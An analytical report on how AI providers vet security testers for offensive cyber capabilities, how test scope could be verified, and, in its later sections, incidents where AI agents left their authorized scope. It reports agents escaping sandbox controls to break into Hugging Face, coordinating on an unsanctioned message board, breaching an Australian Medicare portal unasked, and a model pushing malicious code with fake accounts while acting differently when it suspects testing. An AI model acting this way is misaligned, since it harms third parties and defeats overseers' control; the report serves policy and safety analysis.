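Daybreak is off until an administrator enables it, and users of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, usually have to switch it on as well. OpenAI suggests that new members test their access by asking for a proof of concept for a known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. They are supposed to run the proof of concept only on their own machine. Nothing in the request shows whether the user will later run the same code against someone else's website.

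OpenAI deals with that risk through its cyber abuse policy, which covers dual-use work done "without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization". A tester with a genuine contract therefore breaks the policy by testing a system the contract excludes. The policy may also cover conduct that US hacking law does not, such as disrupting Harbour Shop's site by carelessly exceeding its rate limit.

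Under the participant terms of August 9, the day before OpenAI announced the two tiers, the customer guarantees that everything in its application is true and must tell OpenAI about material changes. False information is a material breach of the contract. OpenAI can suspend or end access at its own discretion, without a refund, or demand more documents before it lets the customer continue.

The customer must also indemnify OpenAI, which means covering OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim over use that violated the terms. The usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply, although there is an exception for government bodies that can't legally accept such a clause. If a tester attacked the company behind Harbour Shop's payment page and that company sued OpenAI, the tester's firm would have to pay. This gives firms a strong reason to be careful, but OpenAI can recover only what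 the firm can afford, and the indemnity doesn't pay the payment company directly.

OpenAI's rules for Daybreak are confusing for firms that test other companies' systems. Customers may use Daybreak on systems they don't own if they have explicit authorization, but OpenAI also restricts it to internal work and excludes "externally offered security services", which is what a penetration testing firm sells. OpenAI points customers with outward-facing work to a separate Daybreak Partner Program. A firm hired by Harbour Shop should get a written answer from OpenAI before relying on either rule.

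### Checked, attested or left to contract

A provider can check a requirement itself, accept the applicant's attestation, or write the requirement into the contract and act if it learns of a violation. The table sorts the main requirements by how each provider treats them.

| Requirement | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant is a real person or business | Checked | Checked |
| The applicant has relevant experience | Checked for Red Team Access, partly from documents the applicant supplies | May ask, but publishes no standard |
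| The account is hard to steal | Attested, with some settings enforced by software | Checked for individuals' security keys; Red requires single sign-on |
| Staff have passed background checks | Attested for the two higher tiers | Not listed |
| The application is accurate | Partly checked | Partly checked; otherwise attested, with penalties |
| Someone with authority permitted each test | Attested by in-house and government teams | Left to contract |
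| The work stays within scope | Left to contract | Left to contract |

Both companies check facts that someone else has already recorded in a form they can use. Governments issue passports and register companies, and manufacturers build security keys whose model can be verified. No comparable register lists who currently has permission to test which server. OpenAI can therefore check the exact model of a user's security key, but it takes the user's word that the target's owner has agreed to the test.

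### Does either company check the target?

Suppose a four-person firm has Red Team Access and approval to offer penetration tests as a managed service. Harbour Shop hires it to test the login page, and one of the firm's testers asks Claude to write an exploit. Under Anthropic's published process, the firm doesn't have to provide the shop's name, the signed statement of work or the dates of the test. Its access would still work after the contract with Harbour Shop ended.

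A few of the published requirements come closer to verifying authorization for a specific test. A small testing firm may submit a statement of work, but the document is for a past job and Anthropic lets the firm remove details from it. Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they are authorized to test certain types of systems, which might well mean naming the operator of a particular power grid. It is unclear from the public rules whether they must show this again for each test.

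OpenAI's August terms for governments limit use to approved missions, government environments or "government-validated protected infrastructure". The terms are for defensive work and forbid offensive operations, and they don't describe how the validation happens.

Anthropic runs one technical test of control. Customers who use Claude through a cloud service must run a command that proves they administer the cloud account. This resembles proving control of a domain, but it verifies only the account that will use Claude. It doesn't show that the tester controls the target, which may be outside that account.

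OpenAI asks users whose requests it has blocked to send a short, redacted description of the task and say whether it involves systems they own or are authorized to test. It tells them not to send exploit targets or other companies' confidential data unless it asks for them. This restriction is sensible because a support inbox full of unpatched targets would be valuable to thieves, but it means the usual appeal doesn't give OpenAI enough information to contact the target's owner.

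The published documents don't show either company checking the target of an individual engagement, but that doesn't prove it never happens. Both companies may ask applicants for more information, OpenAI's terms let it demand further documents at any time, and large customers deal with account teams in private. A reviewer might phone a client or read an authorization letter without the company describing this in a public guide.

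### The position of independent bounty hunters

Independent bounty hunters can't apply for either company's offensive tier. Anthropic offers them Defense Access instead, and OpenAI offers them Daybreak Blue. OpenAI says some individuals may have access to Red, its offensive tier, as an exception.

How much this matters depends on the flaw. Defense Access includes confirming that a flaw is real, which should cover using one Harbour Shop test account to try to open another's order. Exploit development belongs to Red Team Access. The boundary between confirming a flaw and developing an exploit is hard to find in practice, as the experts' disagreements in *CyberDualEval* suggest. A hunter whose reward depends on severity will often work close to it.

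Individuals had broader access before October. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, van de Meer (2026) describes applying from a private account on September 26. He showed an ID, answered questions about his work, and gave his blog and public profiles as evidence. According to the portal, the access covered basic penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounties. Ten days later, Anthropic reserved penetration testing and red teaming for organizations.

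Anthropic let existing members keep using the models they already had under the old terms, but moved them to the new tiers for newer models. An older model may therefore help someone in van de Meer's position with a penetration test that a newer, more capable model would refuse. This is a reasonable way to phase in a stricter rule, but it could confuse people who assume that one approval covers the same work on every model.

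A bounty hunter could try to qualify as a company. Anthropic accepts one recent credit for a publicly listed flaw as evidence from a testing firm, if the credit is in the firm's own name. This route has no minimum number of staff. The firm would also need an Enterprise or API account and would have to attest to all the security controls. A hunter who has only personal credits would need a company at least a year old and a second certified tester. Meeting the listed requirements doesn't guarantee approval.

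A firm approved for Red Team Access can use it for bug bounties without the extra approval that client work requires. Anthropic counts independent bounty research as internal use, at every tier, if the researcher does it "within the program's rules". "The program" presumably means the bounty program, although elsewhere on the same page it means Anthropic's own. Either way, the researcher is still responsible for following the bounty rules.

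Two people could therefore test Harbour Shop with the same permission under its public policy, and only the one who owns a company might get help writing an exploit. Anthropic can defend the difference, because a company is harder to replace than a personal account and has more to lose from a ban. But both people have the shop's permission, which is unusually easy to confirm because it is public, so the rule sorts them by how easily the provider can hold them accountable.

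### False blocks, delays and gatekeeping

Many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Van de Meer applied after a safeguard stopped Opus 5.5 during a programming session and an older model took over. He hadn't planned anything offensive, and he had run into similar blocks while tracking down a bug in FreeBSD, an operating system. Anthropic's filters examine everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user can trigger them without typing anything suspicious.

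Van de Meer still supports the restriction. He sometimes finds strangers' cameras exposed on the internet and warns their owners, and he knows that a burglar could use the same skills. He writes that he would have been more worried if Anthropic had no such restriction.

Vetting was quick for some early applicants. AppSec Santa describes a block in the morning and an approval the same afternoon. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* reports a wait of a few days. These are individual accounts, and people who were approved quickly may have been more likely to write about it. By October 24, Anthropic's target was seven business days for everyone. By December 2, it had shortened the target to two days for Defense Access, but high demand was causing it to miss its two-week target for Red Team Access.

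Firms can manage a two-week delay if they apply before they need access, since one approval covers many engagements. The delay is more serious for a company that finds an intruder in its network and has never applied. Even the two-day target for Defense Access would have been too slow for Hugging Face, so a company that expects to use Claude in an emergency should apply in advance.

Both companies warn approved members that the safeguards may still block legitimate work. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Anthropic's approval still ruled out writing ransomware, but to the researcher this limit looked "more of a suggestion" than a hard control. The same filter may stop a harmless debugging session and also miss a carefully worded harmful request.

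Vetted users can also lose access through no fault of their own. In November 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it had corrected a technical problem in its verification process and removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue as a result. It apologized and invited them to reapply, but didn't promise to restore their access or say how many people were affected. Its support staff can't overturn a verification decision or explain the checks behind it, so an honest applicant may not know what to fix. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence.

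Other objections concern power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new source of it, because AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the best tools. A testing firm without access may lose work to a rival that has it, even if its own testers are better.

In October, Anthropic published its reasons for turning organizations away. It considers the nature of the work, whether it can confirm who the applicant is, the legal environment where the applicant operates, and whether anyone could divert the applicant's access or compel the applicant to share it. It is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

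These are sensible concerns about a tool that could help attack a power grid, but they have little to do with whether a system's owner has agreed to a test. Anthropic could turn down a firm because of the country it works in or the other customers it serves, even if the firm has a signed contract and a client who can be reached to confirm it.

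## Could a provider verify the scope of a single engagement?

Trusted access programs check a tester once and then mostly rely on the tester's honesty. Anthropic tells organizations that use outside testers to have the testing firm apply, so the client whose systems are at risk may never deal with Anthropic. A provider could instead check each engagement before its model helps with anything risky. Cloud companies and sellers of security scanners have tried parts of this.

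### How AWS approved tests one at a time

Until March 2019, AWS customers had to request approval before a penetration test of the machines they rented. According to *How do I fill out the AWS Penetration Testing Request Form?*, a guide the testing firm Triaxiom Security wrote for its clients, the customer had to submit the form at least 48 hours before the test. It listed the target machines, the testers' IP addresses, the start and end times, the expected traffic and two emergency contacts. The customer also confirmed that someone could stop the test immediately. AWS usually replied within a day. If testers started early, AWS might block their traffic, which Triaxiom writes had happened before.

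According to Rhino Security Labs' *Support*, customers opened the form from the root login, the most powerful login on the account. So AWS could tell that the request came from someone who controlled the rented machines, without reading the testing contract or phoning anyone. An AI provider usually has no such relationship with the target's owner.

The paperwork could involve several parties. *Tenant Application Penetration Testing*, a manual page for a UK government hosting platform built on AWS, divided the questions between the tenant, whose application was the target, and the tester. The tenant explained why the test was happening, while the tester gave the dates and an emergency contact and said whether the test could be stopped immediately.

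AWS dropped the requirement for eight services, including its virtual machines and databases, without giving a reason in its notice. *AWS Increases Security Scan Freedom*, by an engineer at the identity company Auth0, suggests one. Auth0 had to get approval for more than 120 AWS accounts and then finish scanning within the allotted time, which it typically managed only monthly or quarterly. After the change, it built a system that scanned continuously and collected more than 3,800 of its own public IP addresses in a week. A monthly scan would have missed many short-lived machines, so the approval process was probably making some customers less secure.

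In place of approval, AWS relied more on holding customers responsible afterward. If someone complained about a test, AWS forwarded the complaint to the customer, who had 24 hours to explain the cause and what they had done to prevent a repeat. Customers were also liable for any damage to AWS or its other customers. But AWS kept prior review for exercises more likely to affect other people. It now asks customers who want to run network stress tests above its limits to submit a request at least 14 business days in advance.

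AI providers face a similar choice, but AWS was mainly protecting its own network and customers, and it could cut off a test that went wrong. If an AI provider wrongly approves a test, the test could damage a third party's system, which the provider can't restore.

### Uploading the contract

A provider could have the tester upload the statement of work or authorization letter. A reviewer or a model would record the document's targets, methods and dates on the tester's account, and the provider would refuse help with anything outside them.

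Some of these documents would be easy for a provider to use. NCC Group, a testing firm, has an *Example Authorisation Form* on which the client lists IP addresses, web addresses, test accounts and contacts. NCC Group supplies the addresses its own traffic will come from, and tells the client that activity from any other address is not part of its authorized test. If the provider's model was running commands, the provider could compare most of these details with what the model was doing.

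But NCC Group takes the client's word that the listed systems are the client's to test. If another company hosts any of them, the form makes the client responsible for getting that company's permission. An uploaded copy of the form is therefore evidence only of what the client agreed to, and only if the copy is genuine. A provider that has never dealt with the client can't recognize the client's signature, and a convincing letterhead is easy to fake.

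Forging a contract takes a little more work than typing a claim, so the check would deter some attackers. In the earlier invented example, 100 of 10,000 requests were malicious. Suppose 95% of honest testers upload a contract and 60 of the 100 attackers forge one. The malicious share among those who pass would fall only from 1% to about 0.6%.

Genuine contracts can be misleading too. The Iowa courts' rules gave two different sets of hours, and clients often change a test by phone or email without updating the paperwork. The provider would bear most of the burden of this check, because it would need people who can read testing contracts in many languages. Testers would also have to get each client's consent to share the document.

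### Proving control of a domain

Some AI testing services already refuse to attack a website until the customer proves control of it. AWS sells one called AWS Security Agent, which it has since made part of a product named AWS Continuum. AWS's *Enable an application domain for penetration testing* sets out the steps:

1. The customer enters the domain to test, and AWS generates a unique token.
2. The customer puts the token in a TXT record, which is a text entry in the domain's DNS settings, or in a file at a fixed address on the website.
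3. AWS looks for the token and, if it finds it, lets the agent test the domain.

F5's customers can also verify an application by adding a DNS record or uploading a file (*Verify Application in Web App Scanning*). Aikido, which sells AI penetration tests, argues that every AI penetration testing system should enforce authorization technically rather than accept users' declarations.

For a contracted test, this is much better evidence than an uploaded document. Harbour Shop's testers would send the token to the shop's administrator, who would add the record. An attacker can't copy the record from an old job, because the provider would issue a new token each time. The step also requires somebody who can change the domain to cooperate with this particular test. It takes almost no effort from the provider and a few minutes of the administrator's time.

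Proof of domain control doesn't show that the administrator had the right to approve a test, or which methods and dates the shop agreed to. *Verifying Domains*, from Pensar, another AI testing service, tells customers that verification both proves they control the domain and authorizes Pensar to test it. Combining the two is reasonable if the customer is the owner and has read the terms, but a junior employee with access to the DNS settings could pass the same check without asking anyone.

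A file on the web server doesn't always prove ownership. AWS describes it as proof because only owners and authorized administrators can create one, but an intruder who has already broken into the server may also be able to. A provider that accepted the file would then help the intruder go further. Someone who takes over an abandoned subdomain could also add a file at that address. A DNS record is harder for such people to add, because doing so usually requires access to the domain's settings.

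A single record can also cover too much. When an AWS customer verifies a domain by either method, AWS automatically accepts its subdomains. If Harbour Shop verified `harbourshop.example`, the check would also pass for `pay.harbourshop.example`, where the shop can't permit tests.

IANS's *Researcher Manipulates AWS AI Pentester Beyond Authorized Targets* (July 2026) reported that the researcher Richard Fan had got AWS Security Agent to target websites he didn't control by manipulating DNS records to confuse its ownership check. DNS is generally an awkward basis for permission because whoever controls a domain name can point it at someone else's machine, even after passing the check. A provider should therefore look up where the name leads just before the test and keep checking during it. In 2019, AWS similarly told its customers to verify who held each IP address before testing because cloud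 addresses change hands.

Some authorized testers can't complete the proof. AWS lets them open a support case to explain why they may test the target, but someone at AWS then has to judge an explanation or a contract. Bounty hunters are worse off. Harbour Shop's policy lets thousands of strangers test its main site, and the shop won't add a DNS record for each of them.

### Reading scope from a bounty platform

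Suppose a bounty platform gave AI providers a live feed of its programs' scope. A researcher would link their platform and provider accounts. The provider would receive the list of programs open to that person and check each target against the current rules. When Harbour Shop changed its policy, the model could follow the new version within minutes.

The platform also has information about the researcher that isn't in the public policy, such as an invitation to a private program or a restriction on their account, and it could share this through a feed.

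The feed would be only as reliable as its data. HackerOne stores each version of Anthropic's old disclosure program with an exact time, which would help settle arguments about which rules applied. But in the final version, from May 7, 2026, the field for HackerOne's standard safe harbor is still set to "true", although the text states that the program no longer takes reports and directs researchers to a different one. The field for scope exclusions is empty, as it is for Anthropic's bounty program. Software that read only these fields would treat the old program as having legal protection and no exclusions.

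A model could also read the text, but it would face the same ambiguities as a human researcher. HackerOne's switches for submissions and payment wouldn't resolve them, because neither records permission to test. If a provider treated "not accepting reports" as "not permitted", it would block some legitimate work. If it treated "accepting reports" as permission for any method, it would approve denial-of-service attacks. Platforms could fix much of this by adding a field with three values: test freely, ask first, and don't test.

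AI testing services already connect scope data to models in a simpler way. In AWS Security Agent, an administrator defines the scope in a console and other users run tests within that scope. XBOW customers set the targets, rate limits and permitted hours, and its agents work within them. Software can enforce the scope in both systems, but the customer enters it, so it records what the customer claims to be allowed to test.

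The people who write the scope list may not know everything that belongs on it. XBOW reports that in one engagement its system found 530 endpoints (addresses where an application accepts requests), while the client's team had expected 15 to 30. If a feed had named only 30, the provider would have had to guess whether the other 500 were in scope.

Platforms would have to pay to build such a feed and keep it secure, and companies would have to clean up their listings. Companies with private programs would also have to let the platform tell an AI provider that those programs exist. The feed wouldn't help verify an ordinary penetration test, which usually has no bounty listing.

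### A permission the owner signs

The owner could also issue a digital permission that names the targets, methods and dates, and sign it so that any change can be detected. NeuroSploit, an open-source program that directs AI models through penetration tests, uses a version of this. In October 2026 its developer described its signed tokens as "authorization proof" (dos Santos, 2026, in *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration*), but whether they prove authorization depends on who signs them.

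A paper from the month before gives the details. dos Santos (2026), in *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, specifies a token with fields for the client's key, the engagement, the tester, the targets, the most dangerous kind of action allowed, and the start and end times. The program should then apply this rule:

> Allow an action only if the signature is valid, the current time is within the permitted period, the token isn't a replay of an old one, the token names this copy of the program, and both the token and the tester's own settings allow the target and action.

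The tester's settings can narrow the permission but never widen it. Short lifetimes and a list of canceled tokens deal with changes of mind.

The signature is the weak point because NeuroSploit currently uses HMAC, a method in which the same secret key creates and checks signatures. The tester's program needs the key to check a token, so the tester could use the key to create one. Dos Santos acknowledges that the current form "proves holder-of-key, not client intent". A tester with no client could sign a token for Harbour Shop's website, and the program would accept it.

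The tokens described in the October paper don't show the owner's consent. Without evidence from outside the program that the client wrote the token, a provider should treat it as the tester's own declaration that software can enforce. The commands published for the October experiment didn't use a token. They loaded a scope file that the tester had written, which was enough for a practice lab.

The September paper recommends a better design that NeuroSploit hasn't adopted yet. The client would keep a private key for signing permissions and give the tester a matching public key that can only check signatures, so only the client could issue a permission.

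A provider would still need to know that the public key belonged to Harbour Shop. The shop could publish the key in its DNS records, which would also show that it controlled the domain. The provider would then have to trust that whoever used the private key had the authority to approve testing for the shop. A valid signature would not prove that authority, since the state courts in Iowa could have signed a valid token for the county's building.

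A signed permission also can't keep a test in scope unless software checks the actual target against it. In dos Santos's tests, NeuroSploit rejected permission tokens that were altered or signed with the wrong key. But when a run's main target was outside the permission, the program scanned it anyway and logged the start of the test as allowed. The developer lists this as the first thing to fix.

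This check would put most of the work on system owners, who would have to learn to issue, protect and cancel keys. A bank could manage that, but a small retailer would probably ask its testing firm to do it, and then the tester would hold the key again. For bounties, owners could use the same method to sign a public policy that applies to anyone who follows it, instead of signing for each researcher.

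### Asking the owner

As a last check, the provider would ask Harbour Shop whether it authorized the test. The provider would find a contact without relying on the phone number in the tester's letter, and give the tester's name, the targets and the dates. Someone with authority over the systems would confirm or deny the authorization.

The call is the only one of the five checks that warns an owner who knows nothing about the test. If an attacker claimed to be working for Harbour Shop, the call would expose the lie and alert the shop to the planned break-in. A forged contract or a refused DNS check would leave the shop unaware.

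An answer can still be wrong, whether it is yes or no. DJI's bounty staff said yes, but the company's lawyers later disputed it. During a secret exercise, the security desk would say no because it wouldn't know about the test. The provider could ask each client to name a contact who does know, but an attacker would name an accomplice. The provider would therefore first have to confirm the contact through the company's main office, and that call could alert the people the exercise was meant to surprise.

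Many owners would not reply, like just over half the companies in the experiment by Gamero-Garrido and colleagues. An AI company might get more replies, but a popular target would then get a steady stream of calls about people it had never heard of. Criminals could also pose as an AI provider, phone a company to "confirm" a test, and learn when its defenders expected suspicious traffic.

Calling the owner is the slowest and most expensive check, and it leaves much of the work to someone who isn't the provider's customer. It makes more sense for a few dangerous engagements, such as a test of a power grid, than for every test of a login page.

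### One week at Harbour Shop

Suppose Harbour Shop hires a small firm to test its main site and checkout from Monday to Friday. On Wednesday the shop's manager emails the firm to say that the checkout is now off limits because a sale is starting early, and that it should test `returns.harbourshop.example` instead. The manager has forgotten that a parcel company runs the returns site on its own server.

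| Check | Monday | After the shop removes the checkout | After the shop adds the returns site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploaded contract | Shows both targets | Still permits the checkout until someone uploads the email | Shows the shop's request, but not the parcel company's consent |
| Domain-control proof | Passes | Still passes | Passes automatically |
| Platform feed | Covers the bounty, not this contract | No help | No help |
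| Owner's signed permission | Names both targets and the dates | Still permits the checkout until it expires or the shop cancels it | Needs a new permission from the shop and one from the parcel company |
| Contact with the owner | The shop confirms | Reveals the change only if the provider asks again | The shop says yes, honestly but wrongly |

The removal is mostly a timing problem. If the shop signed a new permission each morning, Tuesday's would have expired, and the provider would have the right scope as long as the manager made the change before signing Wednesday's. If the manager changed the scope an hour after signing, Wednesday's permission would carry the old scope all day unless the shop canceled it. Either way, the testers would know before the provider, because they received the email.

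The returns site is harder because checking the shop can't reveal something the shop has forgotten. The provider could look up which company holds the server's IP address and ask for a second permission if it isn't the shop. That works if the parcel company has its own network. If it rents a machine from AWS, the lookup shows only AWS, which may well host the shop's own website too.

This test could reasonably combine a DNS record that publishes the shop's key, a permission that expires each day, and a rule that the firm must confirm who runs any newly added server. Together these would add perhaps an hour of work over the week for a shop that already knew how to issue such permissions, but few small shops do.

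### Would the checks have prevented the earlier disputes?

The table shows how each check would have affected the earlier disputes if the tester had needed an AI provider's help and the provider had required only that check. "Worse" means the check would have blocked research the owner allowed or given false confidence about something in dispute.

| Dispute | Contract or letter | Domain-control proof | Platform feed | Owner's signed permission | Contact with the owner |
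|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wineberg and Facebook | Worse: bounty hunters have no contract | Worse: blocks all outsiders | Unchanged | Prevented, if it covered keys he found | Unchanged without a reply |
| CertiK and Kraken | Prevented | Prevented | Unchanged | Prevented | Prevented |
| Finisterre and DJI | Worse: DJI's email would pass | Worse: blocks all outsiders | Unchanged | Prevented, if DJI's lawyers agreed to it | Worse: the bounty staff would say yes |
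| MrBruh and AMD | Worse: no contract | Worse: blocks all outsiders | Worse: an unpaid flaw could look forbidden | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Researchers and Voatz | Worse: no contract | Worse: blocks all outsiders | Unchanged, but leaves a dated record | Unchanged, but leaves a dated record | Unchanged |
| Nightmare Eclipse and Microsoft | Worse: no contract | Worse: blocks all outsiders | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
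| Coalfire's testers and Dallas County | Unchanged: the letter was genuine | Useless for a building | Useless for a building | Prevented, if the county signed | Prevented, if someone asked the county |
| Modern Solution | Worse: the customer's request was genuine | Prevented | Unchanged | Prevented, if the company had to sign | Prevented, if someone asked the company |

CertiK's case is the easiest for the checks. Kraken had not agreed to a test of its alarms, so CertiK would have failed any check that required individual permission. A platform feed would have been less useful. It could have shown that Kraken welcomed research on its exchange, but a feed that only lists systems wouldn't have limited the size of a withdrawal.

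A domain control check would have worked well in the Modern Solution case. The programmer's customer could have proved control of its own shop but not of the supplier's database, which would have given the programmer a reason to stop and ask. But the check would also have blocked every independent researcher in the table, including those whose first steps were plainly allowed.

The signed permission does best in the table, partly because the table assumes an ideal version of it. That version requires the owner to think in advance about passwords that testers might find, get the lawyers to agree, and know which systems belong to someone else. A company that did all that would have had fewer disputes even without the signature. Even an ideal permission to test would not have settled the arguments with AMD and Microsoft, which were mostly about payment and publication.

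### Objections

Clients may not want an AI provider to know about their tests. The contract can reveal which systems worry them, and a thief who stole a provider's store of current permissions would learn which companies were expecting suspicious traffic that week. Under the European Commission's rules for financial firms, very few people are allowed to know about a planned test, and it isn't clear that a provider's reviewers would be among them. Providers could reduce the risk by accepting a short signed permission instead of the whole contract, having software check it, and deleting it after the end date. The provider will see the target anyway if the model itself runs the test, but if the tester only wants help writing code, the provider would have no reason to know who the client is except for the check.

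Delay is a serious objection to calling owners or reading contracts, but much less so to checking DNS records and signatures, which software can do in seconds. Auth0's experience suggests that people would test less often if a provider required a human decision every time. AWS's current rules offer a compromise, requiring no approval for ordinary tests but long notice for exercises likely to affect others. An AI provider could similarly reserve manual review for targets where a mistake could endanger lives, and let incident response teams read their own logs without any engagement check.

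Much security work has no live target to verify. A tester might give the model a copy of Harbour Shop's source code and ask for an exploit to run on a laptop. If the shop uses the same open-source software as thousands of others, the exploit could work against all of them, and the shop's signature wouldn't limit where the tester used it. This is probably the strongest objection, because it applies even if every document is genuine. Engagement checks suit requests for the model to connect to a named system. When the model writes code that could be used elsewhere, the provider still has to judge how much harm the answer could do, as Linder and colleagues propose, and how far it trusts the user.

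An attacker could also split the work between accounts, using one to ask about the flaw and another to ask for the exploit, without mentioning Harbour Shop in either. If several accounts used the same permission, the provider could link their work by its engagement number, but attackers would avoid giving one. The provider could require a permission before writing any working exploit, which would block laptop research, or it could look for related activity across accounts. Monitoring exposed the 2025 espionage campaign, but only after some of the break-ins had succeeded.

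Attackers who want to avoid the checks can use an open-weight model. They can also strip the checks out of open-source testing software, as dos Santos admits about NeuroSploit. The burden would then fall mainly on people who follow the rules. That is a good argument against demanding checks, particularly for tasks that open models already do well. It is a weaker argument against checks that take little effort, which still keep attackers from using the best commercial models. Those checks also help honest testers, because a model given the exclude list can stop them from breaking into the wrong server.

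Finally, providers would have to judge contracts. In the Iowa case, a reviewer in another country would have had to decide whether the testers' use of a cutting board broke the rule against forcing doors. AI companies have no special skill at this. A provider could send unclear terms back to the client, as a careful tester should do anyway, but it would still have to decide whether the answer was clear enough, and a cautious provider would have good reason to keep asking. When AWS held up a test, it was at least controlling the use of its own machines, whereas an AI provider would be holding up an agreement between two other companies about systems that neither had asked it to protect.

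## What changes when the AI carries out the test itself?

An AI provider could run most of those checks before a test begins, or daily during it. That might be often enough if the model only gives advice, because a human tester chooses what to send and may notice that an address belongs to the wrong company. An agent that runs the commands itself can take hundreds of steps without anyone looking, and every step has to stay within the scope.

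Suppose Harbour Shop's testers have a valid contract and give an agent the shop's main website as its target. Everything the agent does on the first page is permitted. Ten minutes later, it follows a link from the basket to `pay.harbourshop.example`, which the payment company runs. Back on the main site, it finds a staff password in a file, then a flaw that shows one customer's address and a button to see the next customer's. The contract is still valid, but it may not cover the next step after any of these discoveries. Human testers face the same temptations, as Wineberg did at Instagram, but they move more slowly and can phone the client.

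Small error rates add up over a long test. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent takes 2,000 actions, and each has a 99.9% chance of being within scope, regardless of what happened before. The chance that the whole test stays within scope is 0.999^2,000, or about 14%. Raising that to 95% would require an error rate of about one in 39,000 actions. Real mistakes probably come in clusters, because an agent that has misread the scope once is likely to misread it again. For the same average error rate, clustering makes it more likely that the whole test stays within scope, but a test that does go out of scope will tend to do so more times.

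Some actions are also hard for anyone to classify. In *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026), professional penetration testers marked which of an agent's actions were out of scope, meaning not permitted. They agreed substantially but not fully, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Agents went outside their scope in three serious incidents between June and July 2026. In the best-known incident, OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack by having them break into software on isolated test machines. Some of the tasks may have had no known solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that got stuck bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and looked for answers on outside services. They broke into Hugging Face's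 systems and parts of OpenAI's own research network.

OpenAI had authorized attacks only on the test software. It couldn't have authorized attacks on Hugging Face's servers, because Hugging Face controlled them and had not agreed to a test.

One of the agents described the attack on Hugging Face as "potentially outside intended scope" and "arguably unauthorized", but carried on to get the solution. Another paused, reasoning that its task was to attack the test software, not an outside company. A different agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline on a message board that the agents had set up without permission. The paused agent wrote that "GO authorization" had arrived and went ahead.

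The second agent had no more right to permit the attack than the first. The Iowa testers also relied on permission from someone who didn't control the target, but their client did have offices in the building. An agent that treats any confident message as permission can widen its own scope without anyone outside the system agreeing.

Other agents refused to join in, and one of them called the activity "clearly unethical". The agents considered asking an owner for permission only after the break-in had started, when one suggested sending a dataset's owner a polite email to request access. A reply on the board rejected this as social engineering, since the email would have gone out through a system the agents had broken into.

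OpenAI is building training exercises to teach models to stay within their original task and permissions, even when they find exposed credentials or meet persuasive agents. It also wants models to stop or ask for help when a task looks impossible. A human tester's rules of engagement normally cover when to stop, but these agents had strong reasons to continue and no good way to give up.

### The Medicare portal

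In the Australian case, OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending, and nobody had asked for a security test. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then turned to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Anyone may use the portal to look up published figures, but the agent got behind the public interface and retrieved non-public data as well.

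OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or other personal information. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the data "not particularly sensitive" and compared the portal's security to a fence that wasn't very high. He said the agent climbed it even though it "wasn't asked to", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

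Providers that watch only for hacking requests can miss incidents like this one. The user asked for research, so a provider checking the user's authorization would have had nothing to verify. The agent needed permission only later, when it met a barrier and chose to get past it.

### A real software project in a British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had authorized more than OpenAI had. It gave its agents internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the filters against cyber misuse with the model providers' permission. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models against a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not permitted.

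Seventeen of those actions came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and the other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5's actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst of these runs, the model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

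AISI accepts part of the blame. It hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid tricking people, because it didn't think models with alignment training needed such instructions. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the task. But agents also left the scope in other runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

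Better instructions might not have prevented the attacks. When AISI (2026) replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

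The last result matters for any provider that plans to enforce scope by asking the model about it, because Mythos 5 could often answer correctly and still do the wrong thing. A human tester who attacked a third party after passing a quiz on the rules of engagement would lose the job, because a harder quiz would not fix the problem. The researchers found similar problems in other providers' models, though Mythos 5 had the worst ones.

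*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* also describes a broader AISI evaluation, which gives a model 100 different simulated security challenges and measures whether it attacks the software supply chains of uninvolved people. Newer Claude models attacked less than Mythos 5, but they said more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If awareness explains much of it, a newer model might behave worse in a real engagement than in the evaluation.

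### Who told the people affected

OpenAI ran the agents in two of the incidents, and AISI ran them in the third. How long they took to notice the problem and tell the people affected varied greatly.

| Affected party | Agents' actions began | Operator noticed | Operator told the affected party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian government | June 19, Australian time | By August 12 | September 10 |
| Hugging Face | Around July 10 | July 19 | By July 21 |
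| GitHub and some of its users | July 25 | July 28 | By August 4 |

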